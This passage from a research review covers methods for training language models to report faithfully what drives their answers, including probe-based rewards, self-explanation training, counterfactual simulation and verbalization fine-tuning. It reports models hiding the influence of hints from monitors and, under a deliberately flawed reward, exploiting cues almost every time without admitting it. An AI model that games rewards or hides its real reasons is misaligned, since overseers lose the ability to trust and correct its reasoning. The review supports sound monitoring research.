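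On two-step questions and hints, the written label changed instead. When the researchers replaced the activations for the bridge entity with those for a different one, the causal effect rate was 61.2 per cent before training and 64.5 per cent after. When they removed the hint, the rates were 59.5 and 62.7 per cent. The computation therefore seems to have stayed much the same.

For two-step questions, the largest shift was the 21 per cent of responses that went from making unsupported claims to having both labels "no". Hong and colleagues interpret this as the model no longer claiming steps it had not taken. But the prompt still requires the model to name a bridge entity, and naming the wrong one counts as a match if the probe detects it too. Some of these responses may therefore make a different claim rather than none.

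The causal effect rate is also surprisingly high for a model that was supposedly bypassing the bridge, since replacing the bridge should then seldom have mattered. The model may have been using the bridge after all, but the result doesn't show this, because a foreign activation can change the output just by disturbing the model.

In the hint task, Qwen3's largest shift was again towards claiming less. In 8.2 per cent of responses, it stopped acknowledging a hint that, according to the probe, had not influenced it. This shift alone would have raised its score from 0.59 to about 0.67, more than two-thirds of the way to the 0.71 it reached. But it would not have made Qwen3 more likely to acknowledge hints that did influence its answers, which matters more for monitoring.

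This shift is even less reassuring because the judge is instructed to count any sign that the model noticed the hint as an acknowledgement, even a sentence that rejects it. In one example, the task is to find the price of one lemon when five cost $2.00, and the user suggests $0.10. Qwen3 correctly answered $0.40, told the user that $0.10 was wrong, and explained where the mistake might have come from. The judge labelled this an acknowledgement. If the probe detects no influence from the hint, such a response counts as unfaithful, and training discourages it. Part of Qwen3's improvement may therefore be that it stopped telling users it had considered and rejected their suggestions.

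Gemma can't have improved mainly by making fewer unsupported claims. These made up only 2 per cent of its responses to hints, and eliminating them all would have raised its score from 0.57 to 0.59. It reached 0.73, so it must have acknowledged more of the hints that influenced it, or been influenced less often. Acknowledging more hints would be the paper's most valuable result for monitoring, but the published breakdown covers only Qwen3, so it doesn't show whether Gemma did this.

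### Checks with second tools

The training aimed to raise the probe's score, so Hong and colleagues also recalculated the internal label with a different tool for each task. For two-step questions, they used the Tuned Lens, which translates the activations of intermediate layers into guesses about the next token. The label was "yes" if the bridge's first token was among the top 100 guesses at any layer. For hints, they checked whether the model's answer switched to the suggested option, a test called Biasing Features. For multiplication, they measured how much the model attended to the partial products while it wrote the sum.

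Every combination of model, task and method improved on these second measures, including Llama with GRPO on multiplication, where the probe's score had fallen. The improvement is therefore not just a quirk of the probes, but the average gain across the nine results in the table is only 0.07 by the second tool, compared with 0.14 by the probe. Part of this difference arises because each result in the table is for the method with the best probe score. Still, Gemma's gain on two-step questions is 0.24 by the probe and 0.07 by the second tool, and its gain on multiplication is 0.11 by the probe and 0.02 by the second tool.

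The second tools also differ in how much they can confirm. The Tuned Lens is the most independent because the researchers trained it on general text without any labels from the task. It agreed with the probe on 86 to 92 per cent of responses, but in most of those cases neither found a bridge.

In the hint task the agreement was 93 to 96 per cent. The researchers acknowledge that they trained the probe to predict the behaviour that Biasing Features records, so the two measures are not independent. A change in the answer still shows that the hint had an effect, and training cannot fake this by altering activations.

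For multiplication, attention agreed with the test of changing partial products on 65 to 78 per cent of responses. Agreement was lowest for Qwen3, at 65.3 per cent. By that test, Qwen3 used the partial products in 66.3 per cent of its responses, so a measure that was always "yes" would have agreed slightly more often. Qwen3's small gain on the attention measure therefore adds little to the evidence from changing the partial products.

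Other researchers have questioned whether an unacknowledged hint shows that a chain of thought is unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026) reports that, in some models, more than half of the chains of thought that Biasing Features marks as unfaithful pass other tests of faithfulness. Models also mentioned hints far more often when they were allowed to generate more text, up to 90 per cent of the time in some settings. Hong and colleagues limited each response to 512 tokens in their main experiments, so some of the omissions may come from this limit rather than a tendency to conceal.

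Another problem is that the probes were trained on the original models. After post-training, the same activations may no longer mean the same thing, and the paper doesn't describe retraining the probes to check. Probes can become less accurate even when the weights don't change. In the paper's appendix, the hint probe's average F1 fell from 0.920 to 0.775 when the researchers switched Qwen3 into a mode where it reasons at length.

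*Drop the Act* (Parekh and Goyal, 2026) avoids this problem in a related experiment that trains models to stop writing once they could give the correct answer. Its probe reads a frozen copy of the original model as that copy processes the trained model's text. Training can then change the probe's output only by changing the text. But the probe no longer measures what the trained model itself computes, so this setup would not suit a reward for writing that matches the model's own reasoning. *Why2Speak* also compares a model's stated reasons with its activations, but does not use its probes in training.

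### Other tasks, a larger model and longer reasoning

Training on one task sometimes improved the score on another. Qwen3 and Gemma gained 0.09 to 0.17 on hints after training on two-step questions, and 0.09 to 0.10 on two-step questions after training on hints. Training on multiplication raised the other scores by at most 0.03, and training on the other tasks changed the multiplication score by between −0.02 and +0.04.

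Hong and colleagues attribute this pattern to the two kinds of change. Learning to report more accurately helps on any task where reporting was the problem, while learning to follow long multiplication helps only with multiplication. Qwen3 could also have learned a general habit of claiming less, since its largest shift on both of the first two tasks was from unsupported claims to "no" on both labels. This habit would raise the score on any task where the model had been claiming too much, even if the model had no information about its own computation.

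The researchers also tested a larger model, Qwen3-14B, on multiplication, without training it. They changed partial products directly, so the result doesn't depend on a probe. The larger model was more accurate than the 8-billion-parameter version (0.805 compared with 0.763), but its score was lower (0.524 compared with 0.590). Its sum followed a changed partial product 46 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for the smaller model. A more capable model can do more of the calculation without its written steps, so this kind of mismatch may become more common as models improve. But this is one more model on one task, and the researchers draw no general conclusion from it.

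Qwen3 can write a long reasoning trace before its final answer, which the main experiments had switched off. With the trace on, the model followed hints less often, but its score on the hint task fell from 0.586 to 0.352. The trace discussed the hint in about two-thirds of responses, including many where a newly trained probe detected no influence from the hint, so the rate of unsupported claims rose from 9 to 60 per cent.

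By the usual standard of the hint test, this was a large improvement. When a hint drove the answer, the model acknowledged it somewhere in its full output at least 90 per cent of the time, but in its final answer only 24 to 41 per cent of the time, so a user who never sees the trace would miss most of these admissions. CIA treats a needless mention of a hint as equally serious as concealing a hint's influence. For monitoring, the needless mention is usually preferable, because a person can investigate it and find nothing, but can't investigate an influence that the model never mentions.

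Post-training still worked on Qwen3 in this mode, but the gains were small. Rejection sampling raised the score by 0.050 for the full output and 0.037 for the final answer alone, while DPO raised it by 0.043 and 0.076, respectively. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which always reasons at length, only one of the four comparisons showed a significant gain, 0.078 on the full output with rejection sampling. About half of this model's responses originally contained no answer letter, and rejection sampling also taught it to finish its reasoning and answer. The researchers trained each of these models only once per method, so they don't know how much the results vary between runs.

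### Knowing the strategy in advance

The method requires researchers to know what to look for. They must name one strategy for each task, build a probe that detects it, and decide what counts as stating it. Hong and colleagues chose tasks where researchers agree that a tool can detect the strategy. TwoHopFact provides the correct bridge for every question, the team inserted the hints themselves, and the multiplication prompt specifies the procedure. A developer training a model to repair software or give medical advice would have none of this information.

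A yes-or-no label also treats every other strategy as the same. In multiplication, "no" is meant to indicate that the model recalled the answer. But a model might calculate the last digits properly and estimate the first ones, and neither label describes this. If its written sum was also incoherent, the labels would match and the response would count as faithful, even though the text didn't explain how the model got its answer. The method can confirm or reject one explanation that people already had in mind, but it can't reward a model for revealing a strategy they hadn't thought of.

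Hong and colleagues expect better interpretability tools to fit into the same training process without other changes. A better tool would make the labels more accurate, but people would still have to choose the strategy. They also point out that longer problems combine several kinds of reasoning, which may require conflicting training. A model solving a word problem might need to follow its written arithmetic more closely while claiming fewer of the facts it appears to look up. The researchers trained these habits on separate tasks and leave open whether one round of training could produce both.

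## Training models to describe their own activations

Hong and colleagues used a probe to check what a model wrote. Researchers can also ask a model about its own activations and train it to answer correctly. This works only if the information is present in the activations, if some tool can read it (otherwise researchers don't know the correct answer), and if the model reports it in words. Suppose a model has to subtract 4 from 7 and look up the colour for 3 in a table. The 3 is present if the model computes it to find the colour, readable if a probe can recover it, and reported if the model writes that it subtracted. Experiments in 2025 and 2026 showed that one of these conditions can hold without the next.

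### Interpretability results as training answers

Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, used existing interpretability tools to produce the correct answers to questions about a target model. They left the target unchanged and fine-tuned a second model, the explainer, to give the same answers, using the ordinary loss for predicting text.

Li and colleagues trained explainers on three kinds of question. One kind is about what a feature responds to. If a feature is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good answer is "city names". The features came from sparse autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B, and the correct descriptions came from Neuronpedia, a public database of automatically generated labels. Since a feature is a list of numbers, the researchers could insert it into the explainer's input where a word would normally go.

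Another kind of question is about how changing the target's activations would affect its answer. The researchers used a method called activation patching. They gave the target the text "Paris is the capital of", replaced the activations at one token with those from "Rome is the capital of", and recorded whether the answer changed from France to Italy. The explainer received the text, the inserted activations and their position, and had to predict whether the answer would change, and to what.

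The remaining questions adapt the hint test. The target answered a multiple-choice question that included a line such as "Hint: The answer is B", and the explainer had to predict what the target would answer without that line. Li and colleagues balanced the intervention and hint questions so that the target's answer changed in about half the cases.

This table compares an explainer made from the target model itself with one made from another model. The score for feature descriptions is a language model's average rating out of 100. The other scores are the percentage of predictions that were exactly right.

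| Question | Target | Explainer made from the target | Explainer made from the other model | Target without training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature description | Llama 3.1 8B | 76.2 | 70.3 | 40.1 |
| Activation patching | Qwen3 8B | 64.0 | 54.1 | 5.0 |
| Activation patching | Llama 3.1 8B | 48.6 | 41.7 | 3.2 |
| Removing the hint | Qwen3 8B | 83.4 | 58.1 | 8.9 |
| Removing the hint | Llama 3.1 8B | 63.8 | 56.7 | 8.1 |

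Training changed every score substantially. Before training, Qwen3 predicted that removing the hint would change its answer in only 8.6 per cent of cases.

The labels used as correct answers for features are sometimes wrong, however. Li and colleagues examined 100 descriptions that received the lowest rating and blamed the explainer alone for only about 28 per cent of them. Vague or wrong Neuronpedia labels accounted for about 44 per cent. In one case, the feature responded to phrases such as "rather than". Neuronpedia's label was about technical terms for computation, while the explainer correctly described phrases that compare or contrast ideas. The explainer can therefore improve on some of the labels it learned from, but a researcher who only compared its answers with those labels would count the improvements as errors.

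### Whether a model explains itself best

Li and colleagues' main hypothesis, which they call privileged access, is that a model trained to explain its own computation will do so more accurately than another model trained to explain it. Every comparison in the table supports this, but their other results suggest that the advantage comes from having similar activations, not from being the same model. Llama 3 8B, a close relative of the target, scored 77.0 on describing the target's features, about the same as the target's own 76.2. When the target was Gemma 2 9B, its instruction-tuned version described the target's features better than the target itself did, scoring 57.1 compared with 43.5.

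Llama 3.1 70B is far larger, but its activations have a different length, so it needed an added layer to convert the features. It scored 63.9 when this layer started from random weights and 74.1 when the researchers first trained it to match the two models' activations. Li and colleagues also conclude that similarity predicts how well one model explains another. A similar model needs fewer examples. With 0.8 per cent of the training features, Llama reached 71 per cent of its final rating, while Qwen3 reached 35 per cent.

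The patching results depend even less on reading activations. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen3 without the inserted activations, its score fell only from 64.0 to 59.9, still above the 54.1 that Llama scored with them. Most of Qwen3's advantage over Llama must therefore have another source, probably that it is better at predicting how Qwen3 responds to such prompts. This is a mild form of the reporter problem in ARC's report, because the explainer can learn to predict what the tool will find without reading the activations that the question is about.

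The hint questions don't require the explainer to read activations either. An explainer made from the target can ignore the hint, answer the question as the target would, and report the result. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) make this point in *Can LLMs Introspect?* about an earlier experiment in which models predicted their own behaviour. They accept that a model simulating itself has privileged access, but they think introspection also requires a separate representation of the model's own state. An accurate prediction is useful to an overseer however the model arrives at it. But a prediction that the answer would change to C describes only the output, not how the hint affected the computation.

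Other tests of privileged access have had mixed results. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3 8B and an instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to predict how they would behave on altered prompts, and each predicted the other's behaviour as well as its own. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's own explanations were more useful for predicting its behaviour than explanations from other models, even stronger ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites a result in which models were no better at predicting their own sampling temperature (a setting for how randomly they choose tokens) than at predicting another model's. Whether a model has an advantage seems to depend on the question, so results from one kind of self-report may not apply to another.

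### Reports that follow a change in behaviour

Fine-tuning a model to explain itself can also change how it behaves. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by always asking the fine-tuned model about the original, so it was describing an earlier version of itself. A developer would want a deployed model to describe its current behaviour.

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, a follow-up with some of the same researchers, tested this by training Qwen3 8B with

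loss = explanation loss + λ × change in behaviour

The training explanations described the original model throughout. The added term penalised the model when its answer probabilities moved away from the original's, but they still moved somewhat, so some explanations became out of date. For example, the original might answer A with a hint and B without it, while the trained model answers B both times.

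In such cases, the trained model usually described its current behaviour. It did so 79 per cent of the time on questions with hints, 63 per cent on whether it would refuse a request from users in different roles, and 82 per cent on moral judgments of people's stories, where the researchers varied whether the story was the user's own. With λ at 0, behaviour changed more, and the explanations fitted the original model better than the trained one.

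Guo and colleagues then patched activations while the model processed a question with a hint, and measured the effect on both its answer and its explanation. The two effects had a correlation of 0.89 across positions in the network, compared with 0.53 for the model trained without the added term. This is evidence that a report can depend on the computation it describes. It is better evidence than the accuracy scores, because an explanation based only on memorised labels should not change along with the answer. But the questions cover only whether and how an answer would change, and the researchers don't claim that the model has access to all its internal computation.

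### Making information readable without making it reported

Li and colleagues trained the model's words directly. Ananthula and Kumarappan (2026), in *Decodable but Not Faithful*, a workshop paper, instead trained the activations behind the words. Each of their training examples contains a problem, a written rationale and a short claim, such as whether a proof is valid. A program that can check the claim supplies the correct label. The loss has three parts:

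loss = text loss + λ₁ × claim loss + λ₂ × consistency loss

The text loss is the usual next-token prediction loss, and the claim loss trains the model to write the correct claim. For the consistency loss, a small classifier called the consistency head predicts the program's label from the average of the activations over the rationale. The head is in effect a probe trained together with the model, so the model's activations can change to make the label easier to predict from them.

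One experiment used Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 on 1,000 examples. In one example, the theorem is that "p and q" follows from p and q separately. Lean accepts a proof that combines the two and rejects one that supplies only p. The researchers wrote the rationales from templates. One rationale was that a proof of p alone isn't enough.

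On 200 test examples, the consistency head, a simple classifier, predicted Lean's verdict correctly every time from the activations over the rationale. The model's written claim was right only 64 per cent of the time, compared with 52.5 per cent without the consistency loss. So in more than a third of the examples, the model wrote the wrong verdict even though the head could read the correct one from its activations. But when the head read the whole sequence instead of the rationale alone, the model's claims were right 99 per cent of the time.

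The rationale nearly gives the verdict away, so the head's perfect score doesn't show that the model had checked the proof. Ananthula and Kumarappan showed this by pairing valid proofs with negative rationales and invalid proofs with positive ones. The head followed the rationale in every case and agreed with the proof in only 1 per cent. A head that read the proof's activations did the reverse. A probe on a passage may therefore detect only what a person could learn by reading it.

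The comparison without the consistency loss also doesn't show that the information was missing. The head in that version was right 51 per cent of the time, about the level of guessing. But the same loss trains the head, so without it the head may have been unable to read anything, whatever the activations contained. Training a new probe on each finished model would distinguish missing information from information the head had not learned to read.

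The model's reports differed most clearly from the information readable in its activations when it had to explain computer code. With the consistency loss, the head identified 12 properties of a program, such as its running time, with 98.6 per cent accuracy on average. The model also wrote these properties correctly as short tags. But when it explained selection sort, which repeatedly moves the smallest remaining item into place, it described adding up a list in a single pass. Its prose also gave the wrong running time, even though its tag was correct. Across all the explanations the researchers reviewed, the prose gave the right running time in about 18 per cent of cases, below the 33 per cent expected from guessing.

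This can happen because the consistency loss rewards activations that reveal the label, whatever the text says. Only the text loss rewards particular words in the explanation. Ananthula and Kumarappan increased the weight on the consistency loss from 1 to 10,000, and the prose didn't improve. The head had become almost perfect during the first pass through the data, so its loss and gradient were close to zero, and multiplying them by a large number made no difference.

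However, the researchers had deliberately trained the model on explanations that didn't match the code, so the text loss taught it to write about the wrong algorithm. The experiment shows that training the activations can't correct bad explanations in the training text, but it doesn't show that a model would produce such explanations if the text were accurate. Ananthula and Kumarappan limit their claim accordingly and recommend scoring the words that the model writes, as Hong and colleagues did when they rewarded agreement with a probe.

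The consistency loss gives a model no reason to write a better rationale, but it can make the model's claim depend more on the rationale's activations. In a test with artificial data, the researchers took a small model's activations over one rationale and inserted them into a run with a different rationale. The claim changed to match the inserted activations in 73 to 89 per cent of cases when the model had been trained with the consistency loss, and in 31 per cent when it had been trained without it.

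### Learned rules that models could not state

A model may be unable to report what it computes unless someone trains it to. *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning*, a blog post from early 2026, describes fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on four tasks. The models learned to answer immediately, without a chain of thought, and then had to explain their answers and the rules. Claude Haiku 4.5, which had the correct rules, graded the explanations.

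The easiest task was to sort a list of numbers in increasing order. Another was the table lookup from the start of this section. One table gives a number for each Greek letter, and another gives a colour for each number. The model sees two letters and must find the colour for the difference between their numbers. The instructions never mention subtraction, and the tables change every time, so the model can't memorise the answers. The researchers designed the task this way so they could be fairly confident that the difference was present in the activations, but they didn't check with a probe.

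The other tasks were chess puzzles and Hot Square Capture, a game the researchers invented. Each player has one piece on a four-by-four board and can capture the opponent's piece only when moving from a "hot" square. The hot squares form a checkerboard pattern.

The models became more accurate on all the tasks, but their explanations of chess and Hot Square Capture didn't improve along with their play. The models usually made up rules for these games, such as one that required the square between two pieces to be hot. They could often explain the sorting rule, though they sometimes described it as alphabetical order. They may have guessed this rule, because increasing order is the most obvious one for a list of numbers. In a version of the lookup task that used addition, the models often named the right rule, but they had guessed it about as often before any training.

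Letting the models reason in writing didn't solve the problem. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train both models on Hot Square Capture, with a chain of thought before each move. Both learned to play, but their reasoning about the rules was incoherent or unreadable. When asked for the rules afterwards, Llama gave incorrect ones and gpt-oss-20b still said it didn't know them.

These failures don't prove that the models lacked any way to report the rules. The models had learned the tasks narrowly. For example, after learning to sort, they were often noticeably worse at inserting a new number into a sorted list. Long training on chess also damaged their ability to explain anything about chess. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites several studies in which models did state rules they had learned only from examples, and *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes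 this ability as real but unreliable without further training. One commenter on the blog post suggested that a model can more easily report a habit that fits a familiar type of person, such as a taste for risk, than an arbitrary procedure with letters and tables.

Another commenter objected that the researchers had tested only two small models that were not trained to reason, and expected reasoning models to do much better. Emil Ryd, one of the researchers, replied that gpt-oss-20b is a reasoning model. The commenter withdrew that part of the objection and said this made the results more surprising. The objection about size still stands, since both models are small, and the researchers agreed that testing more models would be useful.

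They also proposed training a chess model to justify its moves to a judge that checks each justification against the board. The check would prevent false statements about the position, but the model could still learn to give a sound reason for a move it had chosen in some other way. They would therefore test the trained model on unrelated questions about its own activations, to see whether it had learned to report its computation or only to write better chess commentary.

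## Rewarding reasoning that lets an observer predict the model's other answers

Researchers can also judge a model's explanation by how well it helps a reader predict the model's other answers. Suppose a model recommends a flat and writes that the flat is close to a station. If that is the real reason, the model should rate an otherwise identical flat with no station nearby lower, and someone who has read the explanation can predict this before asking. This test is called counterfactual simulation because the reader simulates how the model would answer a changed, or counterfactual, question.

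The test needs no access to activations. A prediction is correct if it matches the model's answer to the changed question, so nobody has to train a probe or decide in advance which intermediate step to look for. Because the test checks only answers, it can't establish how the model computed them. The model might have judged the flat by its postcode, and reasoning about the station would still let an observer predict its answers as long as the two were correlated.

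*Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) accepts this limit, because researchers have no true explanation for comparison and can only check whether the model's explanation fits its behaviour. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that a model can give different answers and explanations when asked the same question twice, so one failed prediction is weak evidence of unfaithfulness.

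Even without special training, models give explanations that help an observer predict their other answers to some extent. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reading a model's explanation made other models 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points better at predicting its behaviour.

### Training against a simulator

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) trained models to write reasoning that makes such predictions easier. Their method starts with pairs of questions. In one version, the first question contains a cue, such as a professor's opinion, and the second is the same question without the cue, as in the hint test. They used six cues for training and six others for testing. On MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, the training cues changed the answers of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b 35 per cent of the time, and the test cues 16 per cent.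 Every question had two options, so any changed answer moved either towards the cue or away from it.

In the other version, a language model writes a related second question. It might replace "most" with "least", or ask about a mixture of gases instead of minerals. Hase and Potts kept the pairs on which the model and the simulator, a second language model, disagreed about the right answer, so the simulator can't predict the model's answer just by answering the question itself.

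The model answers both questions with a chain of thought. The simulator reads the first question, the reasoning and the answer, and predicts the answer to the second question. If the prediction is right, the reasoning counts as faithful. The simulator also predicts the answer without seeing the reasoning, and comparing the two predictions shows whether the reasoning helped it, misled it or made no difference.

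An untrained copy of the model then rewrites the reasoning that failed, with both questions and both answers in view. If the cue changed the answer, the copy is told to argue for the answer the model gives without the cue, state that the cue is changing its answer, and finish with the cued answer. It has ten attempts to write reasoning that leads the simulator to the right prediction. In a typical first round with cues, about 80 per cent of the reasoning passes without rewriting, and rewriting fixes about 90 per cent of the rest, so about 98 per cent of the questions end up with a good training example.

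Training then uses both the good examples and the failed ones:

loss = −R × log p(good) − 0.4 × R × log(1 − p(bad))

Here p is the probability the model assigns to a piece of reasoning and its answer. The first term falls as the good example becomes more likely, and the second falls as the bad one becomes less likely. The weight R is 5 when the reasoning either helped or misled the simulator. The process runs for up to six rounds, with new responses each time.

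The weight can also make the model follow cues more often. Without the reasoning, the simulator rarely guesses that a cue changed the answer, so most examples in which the reasoning helped are ones where the model followed a cue. Training on them teaches the model both to admit a cue's influence and to follow cues. Hase and Potts found that a weight above 5 can have this effect, while a weight of 5 kept the rate of cue-following roughly constant in sufficiently large models.

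### G-mean, and the gains with cues

Accuracy is a poor measure of monitoring when cues seldom work. If a cue changes 16 answers in 100, a monitor that never reports any influence is right 84 times and catches nothing. Hase and Potts therefore used

G-mean = √(true-positive rate × true-negative rate)

The true-positive rate is the share of influenced answers that the monitor flags, and the true-negative rate is the share of uninfluenced answers that it doesn't flag. If these are 0.9 and 0.8, the G-mean is √0.72, or about 0.85. The monitor that never flags an answer has rates of 0 and 1, so its G-mean is 0.

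Training raised the G-mean for gpt-oss-120b by 35 points on MMLU questions with cues (the paper's abstract calls these accuracy points) and by 31 to 48 points on four other sets of questions, about logic, law and ethics. On the logic questions, the monitor's true-positive rate rose from 12 to 87 per cent, with false alarms on fewer than 3 per cent of uninfluenced answers. The simulator did no better than before when it couldn't see the reasoning, so the improvement came from changes in the model's reasoning, not in its answers. The model's own accuracy usually fell by only 1 or 2 points.

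Prompting raised the G-mean much less than training did. The best prompt, which described exactly how the test worked, raised Qwen3-235B's G-mean by 11 points, while training raised it by about 36.

In one of the paper's examples, gpt-oss-120b is asked how the Sun's pull on Mars would change if the Sun were twice as massive, and a planted note marks the wrong answer, "four times as much", as correct. Before training, the model wrote that this answer was correct and gave no reason. After training, it worked out that the pull would double and said the note seemed physically wrong, but followed the note anyway.

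An overseer would prefer the second response. But the simulator can predict what the model would answer without the note just by copying the answer that the reasoning reached first. The response also follows the script in the rewriting instructions. Before training, the model may have adopted the note's answer without working out the physics. Training may therefore have taught it to solve the problem and then defer to the note, rather than to describe its old procedure better. Successful predictions can't show which of these happened.

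On general questions, the simulator's accuracy rose by only about 2 points, and not all of that came from the reasoning. The advantage of seeing the reasoning grew from 1.5 to 2.4 points on the logic questions and from 1.5 to 3 on one of the two ethics sets. On the other ethics set and the law questions, accuracy improved because the model's answers had become easier to predict even without the reasoning. On MMLU, the simulator's accuracy fell slightly. These general questions are closer to what an overseer would like to ask, since they contain no obvious planted influence for the model to mention.

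### Rewriting, model size and cues that argue against an answer

Hase and Potts also compared rewriting with reinforcement learning alone, which relied on the model producing good reasoning by itself. With rewriting, gpt-oss-120b reached a G-mean of 78 per cent on MMLU after two hours. Reinforcement learning took more than ten hours, even with the simulator that suited it best, so the researchers claim that rewriting is five times as efficient. On the six unseen cues, rewriting reached 81 per cent, while reinforcement learning levelled off at around 67. Reinforcement learning also lengthened the reasoning from 137 words to 187, while rewriting left the length almost unchanged.

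The advantage depends on whether the copy can write a good explanation. It succeeded almost every time with cues, but at most 70 to 80 per cent of the time with general questions. For the general questions, the researchers combined rewriting with 16 sampled responses per question.

Larger models benefited more, up to a point. Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-235B both started with a G-mean of 35 per cent on unseen cues, and training raised their scores to 61 and 70 per cent respectively. But Qwen3-235B was not clearly better than the 30-billion-parameter version, which reported real influences more often but also reported more false ones.

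Training failed most clearly on cues against an answer, such as a comment marking an option as incorrect. It raised the G-mean only from 53 to 57 per cent for these cues, compared with 34 to 72 per cent for cues in favour of an answer. Cues against an answer changed Qwen3-235B's answers 18 per cent of the time, nearly as often as cues in favour of one, which did so 22 per cent of the time.

The model had trained on the same four opposing cues used in the test. It learned to explain their influence perfectly on the training questions but not on new ones. With only two options, an argument against A is an argument for B, so its influence should have been as easy to report as that of a cue supporting B. Hase and Potts compare the failure to earlier evidence that language models handle negation badly. The failure also suggests that the model hadn't learned a general way of checking what had changed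 its answer.

### Teaching admissions before reinforcement learning

In Hase and Potts's work, no flawed reward influenced the models' answers. In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when later training rewards a model for exploiting cues. Before that training, their method, verbalization fine-tuning, teaches the model to admit when a cue influences its answer.

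The researchers used Llama 3.1 8B and two training cues. One was a black square beside an option, and in earlier examples the square had marked the right answer. The other was a wrong answer that the researchers had forced the model to give before it reasoned. When a cue changed the model's answer and its reasoning didn't mention this, Claude 4 Sonnet wrote a replacement. Because a cue often distorts the argument, it edited the reasoning the model had given without the cue, making as few changes as possible to attribute the new answer to the cue. When the cue didn't change the answer, the researchers used the reasoning from the plain question, so the model also saw examples with no influence to report. They then fine-tuned the model on these texts.

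The researchers then used reinforcement learning with a deliberately flawed reward. In 90 per cent of the questions, a cue pointed to a wrong answer and the model was rewarded for choosing it. They compared verbalization fine-tuning with two baselines. One model went straight to reinforcement learning, and the other was first trained to ignore cues. The main measure, also used by Gema and colleagues, was unadmitted cue use, the share of responses that follow a cue without admitting it.

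This table gives averages for the five cues that had played no part in the fine-tuning.

| Preparation | Admission before reinforcement learning | Admission after | Unadmitted cue use before | Unadmitted cue use after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 11% | 9% | 88% |
| Training to ignore cues | 4% | 1% | 2.5% | 99% |
| Verbalization fine-tuning | 43% | 94% | 6% | 6% |

After reinforcement learning, all three models followed the cues at least 99 per cent of the time. Training to ignore cues worked best until the reward favoured them, but the resulting model then exploited them and almost never said so. Verbalization fine-tuning did not prevent the cheating, but it made nearly all of it visible. Turpin and colleagues think this model learned the exploit more easily through its reasoning because it had already started to discuss cues there.

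The 94 per cent is less impressive than it looks, because a model that always follows cues can score well by always admitting it. Before reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned model avoided false admissions on 97 per cent of uninfluenced answers. By the end of training, it admitted influence almost every time. The average of its true-positive and true-negative rates rose from 68 to 77 per cent during training, then fell to 57 per cent. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

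The admissions also became less informative. The fine-tuned model had often named both the cued answer and the one it would otherwise have given. After reinforcement learning, it mostly wrote that it had noticed a hint for a particular option. This still alerts a monitor, but a reader can't tell from it what the model would have answered without the hint, so such an admission would often fail Hase and Potts's test.

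In another run, Turpin and colleagues left three cues out of reinforcement learning. The models still learned to follow them around 70 per cent of the time. Unadmitted use was 15 per cent with verbalization fine-tuning, 63 per cent with no preparation and 66 per cent after training to ignore cues. This is better evidence of a general habit, because the reward never taught the models to use these cues.

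Hase and Potts compared their method, counterfactual simulation training, with verbalization fine-tuning, using gpt-oss-120b on MMLU. Theirs raised the G-mean by 27 points, while verbalization fine-tuning raised it by 5. Both methods rewrite unfaithful reasoning. Verbalization fine-tuning uses a judge to check whether the new text credits the cue, while counterfactual simulation training requires the text to lead to the right prediction. The comparison doesn't show which method would work better before training on a flawed reward, where Turpin and colleagues saw the largest benefit from verbalization fine-tuning.

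Encouraging a model to write about exploits could also help it find them. Turpin and colleagues used cues so simple that models could follow them without any written reasoning, but they warn that on harder tasks, a model that has learned to discuss reward hacks might discover some it would otherwise have missed.

### Rewarding mentions that match influence

In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) used an existing measure of faithfulness as a reward. They inserted text into a question and recorded whether the answer changed (influence) and whether the model's explanation cited the insertion (mention). In one example, the model is asked why Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and it answers that Jordan wants to be helpful. If the question says that Jordan "secretly" stayed late and the model now answers that Jordan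 wants to take credit, a faithful explanation should mention the secrecy.

The measure, Phi-CCT, is the correlation across a set of questions between whether an insertion changes the model's answer and whether the explanation mentions it. Suppose an insertion changes 50 answers out of 100, and the explanations mention it in 40 of those cases and in 10 of the others. The correlation is then 0.6. A model that always mentions the insertion, or never does, scores 0. A correlation can't be calculated from a single response, so the reward for each response is 1 if the explanation mentions an insertion that changed the answer or omits one that didn't, and 0 otherwise. The researchers balanced the data so that half the insertions had changed the answer, so a model that always or never mentioned them would get an average reward of only 0.5.

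Here the model explains an answer it has already given, so the explanation can't affect that answer as a chain of thought can. The reinforcement learning adjusted only the text of the explanations. It raised the correlation for inserted words to 0.536 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.404 in Qwen3 8B. For inserted opinions, such as a teacher's belief that the answer is A, the reported scores rose from near zero to 0.664 and 0.607.

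Cheah and colleagues also fine-tuned the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. The models learned to do this for inserted words, with correlations of 0.537 and 0.552, but still left the words out of their explanations, often claiming that the words had made no difference. The models therefore needed separate training to recognise an influence and to report it in an explanation. For inserted opinions, they report the same scores for yes-or-no answers as for explanations, to three decimal places in both models, so one pair may be a copying error.

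The rewarded explanations became shorter, especially when they didn't mention the insertion. A short explanation is less likely to include a false mention, but it gives an overseer less information. The researchers found no sign that the models were copying the question to make sure they mentioned the right word.

A more serious problem is that the influence labels came from the original model and stayed fixed during training, so they could go out of date, as some explanations did in Guo and colleagues' experiment. Cheah and colleagues acknowledge that some of the improvement might come from the model's decisions drifting towards the old labels, but they didn't measure the drift. Recomputing the labels at every step would keep them current but require more computation.

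### Reporting in general, or one familiar kind of cue

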